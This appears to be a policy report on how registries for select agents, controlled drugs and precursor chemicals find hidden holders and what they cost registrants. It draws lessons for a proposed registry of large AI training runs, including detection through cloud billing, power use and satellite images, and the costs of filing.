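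Laboratories have had no dedicated form for reporting unregistered agents they discover, and have used the form for thefts, losses and releases. In January 2024 the health and agriculture departments proposed a new form, Form 6, and a rule explicitly requiring anyone holding an unregistered agent to report it immediately (Federal Select Agent Program, *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2024). That December, CDC finished its changes to the agent list and left the other proposals to a later rule. On 8 September 2026 the agencies again asked for comments on Form 6, due by 9 November (Learn Laws, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, 2026).

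Even with a better form, people who find unregistered material have a reason not to report it, because unregistered possession can bring civil or criminal penalties and CDC wants the form partly to "assess regulatory violations". A manager who finds an old vial could destroy it without anyone knowing. The 100 reports are therefore a minimum, and there is no good way to estimate how many finds went unreported. A promise not to punish anyone who reports promptly would probably bring in more reports, though it should not cover people who already knew about the material.

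AI developers could easily forget weights in the same way. They save copies of a model at many points during training, and the engineers who know where those copies are eventually leave. A new registry that covers possession should give companies a few months to search their storage and report old weights without penalty. It should also require a search when a company closes a data centre or buys another developer, since the NIH vials were found only because somebody had to empty the room.

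### Holders who did not know

A hospital laboratory can end up with a select agent because an infected patient came in, so the rules require a notice afterwards instead of registration beforehand. Most of the 1,484 notices in 2024 came from laboratories that were already registered. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, unregistered laboratories sent 23 per cent of the 1,391 notices that went to CDC and 44 per cent of the 93 that went to the agriculture department, or about 360 in all.

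An unregistered laboratory that identifies an agent must register, transfer the sample to someone registered, or destroy it. FSAP approved only 22 transfers of this kind in 2024, so the laboratories presumably destroyed nearly all the other samples.

These notices are good evidence about disease but poor evidence about hidden laboratories, because a secret stock of bacteria would show up only if it made someone ill. Of the identifications reported to CDC, 817 came from human samples, 406 from animals and 133 from insects and ticks. Another version of the form covers seizures by federal law enforcement. CDC received three of those in 2015 and none in the next nine years, and the agriculture department received none in the whole decade. Either federal law enforcement almost never seizes select agents, or it does not always send the form.

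The laboratories that received Dugway's supposedly dead anthrax were innocent holders too, and officials found them by working through Dugway's shipping records.

In AI, the companies unsure whether they must register are likely to be those that add training to someone else's model. To apply the European one-third test, such a company would need to know how much compute was used to train the original model, which the developer may never have published. A cloud company could help at almost no cost by automatically sending customers a link to the registration page when their total compute passes a set level.

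### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. It held a working laboratory with nearly 1,000 mice. CDC later identified at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV, tuberculosis and the deadliest form of malaria, along with a freezer labelled "Ebola", according to Lawfare.

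HIV, tuberculosis and malaria are not select agents. CDC reported no select agents at the site, but it relied on the labels and did not test the samples. Local officials later destroyed the material, so it can no longer be tested. On the available evidence, the laboratory may not have broken the select agent rules. It was missing from the registry because the list did not cover what inspectors could identify there, and someone who had read the list could have stayed off the registry legally.

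A House committee that investigates the Chinese government's activities published a report on the case in November 2023. It said local officials had struggled to get CDC to respond, and it criticised the agency for refusing to test anything. CDC rejected the criticism and said its legal authority was narrower than the committee assumed. The committee's members had a political interest in the operator's links to China, but their report correctly noted that no federal rule requires a privately funded laboratory to register merely because it handles dangerous microbes.

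A jury convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, in 2026 of fraudulently selling more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million and of lying to the FDA about his identity, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* lists nine counts of wire fraud, two concerning adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one concerning the false statement. None of the 12 counts concerned pathogens. Prosecutors had also resorted to fraud charges against Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995.

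Zhu's case is still open. The court postponed the August sentencing so that his lawyers could ask for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The sentencing had been delayed again by late October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

Early in 2026, investigators searched a suspected second laboratory in a Las Vegas house that Zhu owned. A house cleaner had tipped them off, according to NTD's *Chinese National Tied to Suspected Las Vegas Biolab Found Guilty*. Officials say items there matched the description of material from Reedley and that someone had moved things from California. Zhu had been in custody since October 2023. His lawyer denies that he had any part in the Las Vegas site, according to ABC30's *Man found guilty on 12 counts for running illegal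 biolab in Reedley* (2026), and the investigation continues.

A code officer and a cleaner found the two sites, and neither was looking for pathogens. An AI registry should expect similar help from electricians, building inspectors and junior engineers. It would need a well-publicised phone number and, above all, staff who answer it and have the authority to visit sites. Reedley's officials knew something was wrong for months before anyone with federal expertise went to look.

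### What suppliers can reveal

Anyone setting up a laboratory has to buy equipment, so sellers ought to be a good source of leads. But the federal government has itself been a careless seller. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, published in October 2026, found that the health and agriculture departments had sold 1,316 pieces of surplus laboratory equipment in four years. Nine were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers subject to export controls, and some of the buyers appeared to be resellers. The departments never told the agency handling the sales that these nine were controlled, and the agency's computer system had no field for that information.

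GAO's investigators then used fictitious identities, including a fake non-profit, to obtain four pieces of lab equipment that experts thought could pose a biosecurity risk, according to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. Most buyers of such equipment are harmless, but a resale breaks the record of who has it, and the same will happen with AI chips as data centres sell older ones.

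Drug-making chemicals provide better evidence because economists have measured the effects of closing large suppliers. In 1995 DEA shut down two companies that had provided more than half of the precursor chemicals for methamphetamine nationwide. In a 2009 study in the *American Economic Review*, Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia compared monthly figures from before and after the closures, relying heavily on records from California.

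| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions involving amphetamines | Down 50 per cent | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Down 35 per cent | Near the old level within 18 months |
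| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50 per cent | Near the old level within 18 months |

People under arrest also tested positive for the drug much less often, but the economists found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. A single event with no unaffected market for comparison is normally weak evidence, but hospital, treatment and police records all changed sharply in the same few months, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have caused that.

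The closures worked because two firms handled so much of the supply, and the effect faded because producers found other sources. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated, since Nvidia designs most of them and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones. A new supplier would need years to build a factory, whereas drug producers needed only months to find another source. But drug producers use up their chemicals and have to keep buying, while a developer that already owns its chips can train on them for years without buying more.

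### Small purchases

Drug producers also turned to ordinary cold medicines. Since 2006, federal law has required American pharmacies to keep medicines containing pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, behind the counter. Buyers must show identification and sign a log, and may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Many states later linked the logs electronically, so a pharmacy can refuse someone who has already reached the limit elsewhere.

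GAO reviewed the results in 2013. Police had found about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories, dumps and similar sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but the number rose to about 15,000 by 2010. One reason was that producers had organised groups of buyers who each stayed under the limit, a practice known as smurfing. Producers had also adopted methods that needed less of the drug at a time. The electronic logs could stop one person from buying too much but could not stop smurfing, and GAO found no sign that they had reduced the number of laboratories.

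Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated in 2014 that state limits on these medicines had cut the number of laboratories by about 36 per cent, mostly small ones. They found no change in the drug's price, purity or use. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, did not depend on American pharmacies.

The pseudoephedrine logs were more useful in aggregate. Jeffery Talbert and colleagues reported in 2012 that Kentucky counties with higher logged sales per person also had more methamphetamine laboratories. A single entry looked like an ordinary purchase of cold medicine, but police could use a county's total to decide where to look. A registry that only blocks transactions above a limit loses this information.

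### Signs of an unregistered run

Companies outside the developer would probably notice the example run, which uses 32,000 chips for 108 days. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company bills it for about 83 million chip-hours. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud companies could identify possible frontier developers from billing data they already hold, without reading a customer's code. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

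Several of the biggest developers own their data centres, so officials would have no outside cloud company to ask and would have to start from the chips. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s. The example cluster would be about 0.2 per cent of that, and nobody's records are accurate enough to reveal a gap so small. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is more than four times the number in the example cluster, even though the sellers were already under strict export rules. Sales records are therefore much more useful for deciding where to look than for proving that every chip is accounted for.

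Electricity use is harder to disguise. The cluster's 45 megawatts would supply about 37,000 American homes. Since November 2025 Epoch AI has published a database of the largest AI data centres, built from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. The group estimates each site's power partly from the cooling equipment visible on the roof and the ground. A developer with its own generators could avoid the electricity company, but aerial pictures would still show the generators. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial pictures of 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, though xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Heat images suggested that 33 were running.

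None of this shows what the chips are doing. A data centre that answers customers' questions uses as much power as one that trains a model. Training does have its own pattern of power demand, which swings up and down because thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings in 2025 as a danger to the electricity grid and proposed ways to smooth them out, which would also make training harder to recognise from outside. Reinforcement learning probably blurs the pattern too, since the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they would for customers.

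Better chips also make the site smaller and harder to find. On Nvidia's newer B200, the example run would need about 13,000 chips and 25 megawatts, and many ordinary data centres are that size.

In a 2025 study of how countries could check each other's compliance with AI rules, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They warned that nobody has yet built or properly tested many of the devices. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and someone inside the company would know whether the chips were training a model.

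### Runs split across sites and countries

A developer can split training across several data centres, as Google and OpenAI have both done with large models. Epoch AI concluded in October 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run, more than 200 times the example's power, over about two dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart if it built fast enough connections between them.

If the example run were split across ten sites, each would use 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which would make satellite pictures nearly useless. But each site would still perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $17 million in chip rental. Even if each site belonged to a different cloud company, every company would see a large customer, and a central registry could add up their reports.

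If the sites were in three countries, no single registry would receive all the reports. Each government would see about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. A law can count the whole run wherever it happens, but officials would need the other governments' figures to know that it applied. A treaty would be the thorough solution, but a few governments could start more simply by exchanging the names of customers above an agreed level.

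Training over the ordinary internet, on chips that many strangers contribute, would be even harder to trace. Jakub Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that it could make runs harder to detect and stop, though they thought chip export controls would still matter. Such runs are small so far. INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers and companies trained across three continents in 2024, took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2,000 times less than the example. These runs have been growing quickly, so the gap is worth measuring every year.

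### Privacy

Pharmacy logs record millions of people with colds to find a few drug producers. An AI rule could be much less intrusive because large runs are expensive. Performing 10^25 FLOP on the example's chips takes about 7 million chip-hours, which costs about $14 million. If cloud companies reported only customers above that level, no student, hobbyist or small business would appear in the reports. Many of the companies that did appear would be serving models rather than training them. They would have to explain that once, a modest burden at that level of spending.

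Those customers still have reasonable complaints. A rival could use a chip-hour total to estimate how large the next model will be. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers and also build competing models or invest in competitors, so a rule that required them to investigate their customers more closely could give them information they should not have. The rule should limit them to the facts they need for billing, and the staff who file the reports should be separate from those who build models.

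American constitutional law allows this kind of reporting but limits how officials can demand records. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions. In 2015, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, it struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A rule requiring routine reports of computing use above a fixed level would resemble the bank rules. A rule letting inspectors demand any customer's records at any time would be more like the Los Angeles law, unless the courts treated cloud computing as a closely regulated industry, like gun dealing.

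### Hiding a run and hiding a vial

| | A vial of bacteria | The example run | The finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Part of a shelf | A data centre with 32,000 chips | One portable drive |
| Power | A freezer, or nothing if the sample is dried | About 45 megawatts | None while in storage |
| Outsiders who would know | Possibly nobody | Chip seller, electricity company, and cloud company or builders | Possibly nobody |
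| When they could notice | When someone opens the box | While the company installs the chips, and for the 108 days of training | When someone uses the model or talks about it |

The example training run would be far harder to hide than the NIH vials. The vials sat in a box for decades, and nobody could have found them through purchases or electricity bills. To hide the run, a developer would need several other companies, and probably a few hundred employees, to keep quiet.

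But the advantage disappears when training ends. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. The electricity bills would still be evidence that something had happened, and might support a prosecution, but they would not lead officials to copies of the model.

Reports from suppliers therefore have to arrive while the chips are still running. On ARCOS's quarterly schedule, officials would first learn of a run that began on 1 January a few days before it finished on 19 April. With monthly reports, they would learn of it in early February and have more than ten weeks to ask questions.

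## Measuring the burden on those who register

Every check that makes an entry more reliable also takes somebody's time or money. Registrants spend hours on forms and money on security and staff, face delays, and give up some projects. American agencies have to publish an estimate of the hours, but almost nobody regularly measures the money, the delays or the abandoned projects.

### Hours on forms

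Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must estimate how long its forms take and invite comments before it renews them, normally every three years. In September 2026, according to Learn Laws, CDC estimated that all the paperwork under the select agent rules takes 8,919 hours a year, which is less than the work of five full-time employees. That averages about 39 hours, or one working week, for each of the 230 registered entities. Their actual share is slightly smaller because unregistered laboratories file some of the reports.

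The new figure is 5,416 hours higher than the old one, partly because CDC corrected earlier underestimates. These appear in CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2024), which allowed each laboratory one hour a year for its security plan, one for its biosafety plan and one for its training records. With nearly 9,000 approved people, the training allowance comes to about a minute and a half per person. CDC's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2023), a version of the same estimate, put the reports of agents found in samples at 917 hours, more than all the security plans, biosafety plans and training records together.

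The estimated total was 4,467 hours in 2020, according to the Federal Register, then 3,504, and is now 8,919. The paperwork itself cannot have grown two and a half times between the last two estimates. CDC received no comments on its 2023 estimate, so laboratories either agreed with it or saw no point in arguing.

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) includes one select agent researcher's estimate that administration took as much as 20 to 25 per cent of his time. In a 2,000-hour year, that is 400 to 500 hours, more than ten times the official average for an entire laboratory.

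Both figures could be roughly right, because they cover different things. CDC counts the time spent filling in forms and keeping required records. The researcher was probably also counting internal approvals, rewritten protocols and meetings with safety staff. Inspectors add to this work when they interpret a rule differently from year to year and scientists have to revise their documents. But the researcher's figure is one person's guess, and Berger and colleagues warn that they spoke to too few people to show how common any burden was. CDC could settle much of this by paying 20 laboratories to record their hours for a few months.

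### Money for security and staff

*Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley) reports that in December 2002 officials expected the new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) puts the number of registered facilities at just over 400 at the end of 2012. Officials may have overestimated how many institutions held the agents, or many institutions may have got rid of their samples to avoid the expense.

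The costs continue after the first year. Laboratories told Berger and colleagues that maintaining security equipment costs about as much as buying it. Vetting one person for Tier 1 agents can cost more than $2,000. Several institutions hired extra safety staff when the rules tightened in 2012, and those staff have stayed busy since. Drug companies often pay contract laboratories to do the work instead, and the contractors include the cost of compliance in their fees. Because the government funds most of the research, complying with its rules uses research money that could have paid for more experiments.

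The 2017 rule requiring laboratories to test their own methods of killing pathogens was expensive, and officials could have reduced that expense. Testing cost about $100,000 for two lower-risk agents and several million dollars for a laboratory with many agents and methods. Universities usually pay for locks and cameras from general funds, but these tests were experiments, so the money came out of research grants.

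In its guidance, FSAP asked laboratories to make the remaining risk "as low as realistically possible" but gave no number. Safety committees did not know what an inspector would accept, so some set extremely strict standards or refused to approve anything. Virus laboratories had the most difficulty. They usually test a treated sample by putting it on living cells and seeing whether the cells become infected. The chemicals that kill the virus also poison the cells, so scientists have to dilute the sample first, which makes the test less sensitive. Nearly a year after the rule came out, several virus laboratories still had no approved method.

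### Papers per million dollars

The best-known attempt to measure the overall effect on research is Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover. They also looked up federal funding for each field. The first two columns below give the study's figures as Morse reports them, and the third is calculated from those figures.

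| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole rise. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

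Even those numbers probably overstate the effect of registration. Federal funding for biodefence rose sharply after the 2001 letters, and a field whose funding jumps usually spends some of the money on buildings and equipment before it publishes anything. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments in high-containment laboratories, or for universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. He worked for CDC, which runs the programme, but these are fair criticisms.

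The Scientist covered the study under the headline "Biosecurity laws hobble research", although the number of papers and the number of scientists writing them had risen after 2002. Dias and colleagues found that more organisations had joined the field and worked together more, but that scientists left it faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. American and foreign scientists wrote fewer anthrax papers together, but only on work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The strictest rules did not apply to that work, so something other than those rules may have caused the drop.

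Researchers can now better test whether registration reduces the number of papers published per dollar of funding, because three species of *Brucella* have come off the select agent list. If it does, papers per dollar on those species should recover over the next few years. Bacteria still on the list would make a good comparison.

### Laboratories that left

The Federal Select Agent Program had 291 registered entities at the end of 2015 and 230 at the end of 2024. It counts 105 withdrawals from 2015 through 2024. According to Berger and colleagues, 27 of these came in 2015 and 16 in 2016. Only three came in 2024. The totals imply that about 17 new entities joined after 2015. The number of approved people has also fallen, from about 13,200 at the end of 2012 to 8,902.

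Entities that left in 2015 and 2016 said their research had changed, they had moved the work to another institution, or they wanted less administrative work. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. The annual reports do not divide the 105 by reason, so nobody can say how many left because of the rules. A smaller registry may be a good result, since keeping samples a laboratory never uses creates risk with no benefit.

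The interviews suggest some of the losses mattered. When the SARS virus joined the list in 2012, many scientists who studied it switched to unlisted viruses. Several veterinary laboratories gave up their registration, partly because they share open rooms and would have had to vet nearly all their staff. Some unregistered animal laboratories stopped testing for select agents because they worried about paperwork and penalties for mistakes, which could delay the discovery of an outbreak. Universities kept hiring people to study tuberculosis, which needs similar containment but is not on the list, so a general loss of interest in dangerous microbes probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

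### The Butler case

Scientists also weigh the risk of prosecution. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory, and the FBI sent dozens of agents. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later said that agents had pressed him into it. In December a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 of 69 counts. Most of the 47 concerned money from drug companies that prosecutors said he had hidden from the university, and others concerned samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence. He received a two-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

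In August 2003 the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the Attorney General that the case could discourage scientists from doing biodefence research. Morse writes that more than one prominent scientist said publicly that they would give up select agents rather than meet the legal requirements. Others reportedly destroyed their microbe collections. Nobody has counted the lost collections, and some would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

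Butler's convictions were mostly about money, so a scientist who kept good records had less to fear than many believed. But the case began when he reported plague vials missing, and other scientists were bound to notice that.

A few years later, Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech, emailed 509 biodefence researchers a survey about their anxiety, and 198 answered (*Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety*, 2009). On a scale of one to five, 64 per cent rated their worry about accidentally breaking the rules and damaging their careers at three or more, while 84 per cent rated their worry about injury or death at work at three or less. She took this to mean that researchers feared the regulations more than the pathogens. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because she counted everyone who chose three as worried on the first question and as unworried on the second.

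In the same survey, 93 per cent of scientists wanted the government to regulate select agents. Their objections were to particular parts of the rules, and about a quarter said the inventory requirement was not useful at all.

### Waiting for permission

An FBI check takes one to a few months for an American and can take much longer for a foreigner. Until it is complete, a new employee can enter the laboratory only with an escort and can do little there. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay people to wait. Berger and colleagues also heard that a doctorate involving research on select agents takes one to two years longer than average.

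In *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*, Wilkie described an early case in which John Galgiani, a microbiologist in Tucson, had to halt his research on valley fever because of the wait for security clearance. The lung disease was striking 50,000 people a year. The fungus that causes it lives in Arizona's soil, so the clearance requirement did little to keep people from getting it. Officials took the fungus off the select agent list in 2012.

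Scientists who study Schedule I drugs have long complained about delays. The official deadlines for an application add up to 38 days, but Nora Volkow, the director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress in 2020 that researchers reported waits of more than a year for a new registration. The DEA does not routinely publish waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell whether a year is typical.

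David Nutt, a British psychiatrist, Leslie King and David Nichols argued in 2013 that the strictest drug laws had held back research on psychedelics, MDMA and cannabis for decades. In their view, the licences, costs and stigma kept scientists from testing drugs that might treat depression or addiction, while the laws did little to reduce recreational use. Research did decline, but the laws were not the only cause. Sandoz, the company that made LSD, stopped supplying it in 1965, five years before the Controlled Substances Act, and drug companies had little reason to pay for trials of old drugs that they could not easily patent. Psychedelic trials also increased greatly in the 2010s, while the drugs were still in Schedule I.

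DEA argues that caution is warranted because these drugs have a market outside the laboratory, some fentanyl relatives can kill in tiny amounts, and United Nations treaties oblige the United States to control them. It also points out that research has grown, with the number of people registered to study marijuana and its extracts rising from 384 in January 2017 to 542 two years later. But those counts do not include people who gave up before applying.

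In an extreme case, the Scottsdale Research Institute in Arizona waited about three years for DEA to publish a notice of its application to grow marijuana. Sue Sisley, the doctor who runs the institute, was testing marijuana on veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder and thought the only federally approved supply, from the University of Mississippi, was too poor for the purpose. The institute applied in 2016, and the law gave DEA 90 days to publish the notice. In June 2019 the institute asked a federal appeals court to order DEA to act, and the court gave DEA 30 days to respond. DEA published the notice in late August, just before the deadline.

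Part of the reason for the silence, which came out later, was that Justice Department lawyers had advised in 2018 that DEA's plan for new growers would break a UN treaty. DEA then had to write new rules, and it approved the first growers in 2021. This was an application to produce a drug, so it is a poor guide to how long ordinary researchers wait. But drafters who promise developers an answer in 30 days should remember that a legal deadline had passed here and nothing happened until somebody sued.

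The 2025 HALT Fentanyl Act tried to remove several of these delays. Besides the faster notice for some studies, it lets one registration cover several sites that an institution runs in the same city or county. A registered researcher who adds another Schedule I drug generally does not need a new inspection. If DEA puts a drug in Schedule I while a registered scientist is studying it, the scientist can continue while DEA considers their application.

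There is little evidence yet about the Act's results. Its interim rules are late, and neither DEA nor the health department appears to have published a count of the notices it has received. Useful evidence would be the number of studies that started under the notice route, the median wait before and after the Act, and any cases of drugs going missing from those studies.

### What a filing would cost an AI developer

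If each of the 90 or so plans that an AI registry might receive in a year took 1,000 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, each plan would cost $200,000. This estimate is deliberately high, since a company would already have most of the document. The table compares it with the cost of renting chips at $2 an hour, assuming they run at the example run's speed.

| Training compute | Chip rental | Filing as a share of rental |
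|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP (the example run) | $167 million | 0.12 per cent |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 1.4 per cent |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 14 per cent |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | 144 per cent |

Paperwork hardly matters for the example run. The cluster costs $64,000 an hour, so leaving the chips idle for three hours would cost about as much as the filing. Vetting 200 people at $2,000 each would add $400,000. The developer would do some of the security spending anyway, to keep rivals from stealing its weights. Similarly, laboratories that already met the Defense Department's rules paid little extra when the select agent rules tightened in 2012. An official estimate for AI should therefore count only the costs the rule causes, including the cost of delay, which the Paperwork Reduction Act's count of hours leaves out.

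President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, which a university laboratory could reach. At that scale, a full plan would cost more than the training. A one-page form, with follow-up questions only if the answers raise concerns, would suit such a laboratory much better than the form for the example run.

Small companies also worry that a fixed threshold will reach them later. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $2.3 million after five years, and a filing would cost nearly a tenth as much as the run. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They estimated that a threshold set relative to the largest run so far would cover about 15 models a year. That would exempt small developers,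 but companies would find it harder to plan around a threshold that rises whenever a competitor trains a larger model.

Some developers would respond as the SARS researchers did and change the work to stay outside the rule. Officials could look for this by asking cloud companies how many runs finish just below and just above the threshold. If 12 runs end between 9 and 10 × 10^25 FLOP and only two end between 10 and 11, developers are probably stopping short to avoid registering. The count would measure avoidance but not whether it does harm, because stopping a run early may reduce risk or just produce a slightly worse model.

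When officials lower a threshold, they could copy the HALT Act's rule for newly listed drugs and let a developer in the middle of a run keep training while the agency reviews its plan.

### Fields that nobody would use

The easiest way to cut the burden is to leave out questions whose answers would not change what an official does. The National Academies took this view of vial counts in a 2009 report on select agent research. Its committee recommended controlling access to the stocks and dropping most counts. The committee also wanted the programme to evaluate its benefits and side effects regularly.

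Some likely questions on an AI form would fare as follows:

| Question | Who would use the answer | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for each stage, dates and sites | Reviewers, inspectors, and anyone checking the cloud company's figures | Yes |
| People who can copy the weights | FBI analysts before the run, and investigators after a theft | Yes |
| Description of the training data | Reviewers, for a few risky subjects such as virology | Only for those subjects |
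| Number of copies of the weights at an approved site | Nobody, since a thief leaves the original in place | Leave it in the developer's log |
| Addresses of every office in the state | Perhaps a court official, who could look them up | No |
| Declaration that safety procedures are adequate | Nobody | No; ask for the test results |

An agency's software can record which answers staff open, so the agency could check its guesses about which answers it needs. After two years, it could ask why registrants should keep answering a question if no official had opened the answers.

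An agency should not always have to limit a registry to information it already plans to use. Counties and reporters eventually learned a great deal from DEA's sales database, which officials had barely used. But distributors already had those figures in their own sales systems. An agency can reasonably collect numbers that a company's computers already produce, even if nobody needs them yet, but it should be able to name the person who will read an answer that takes an engineer a week to write.
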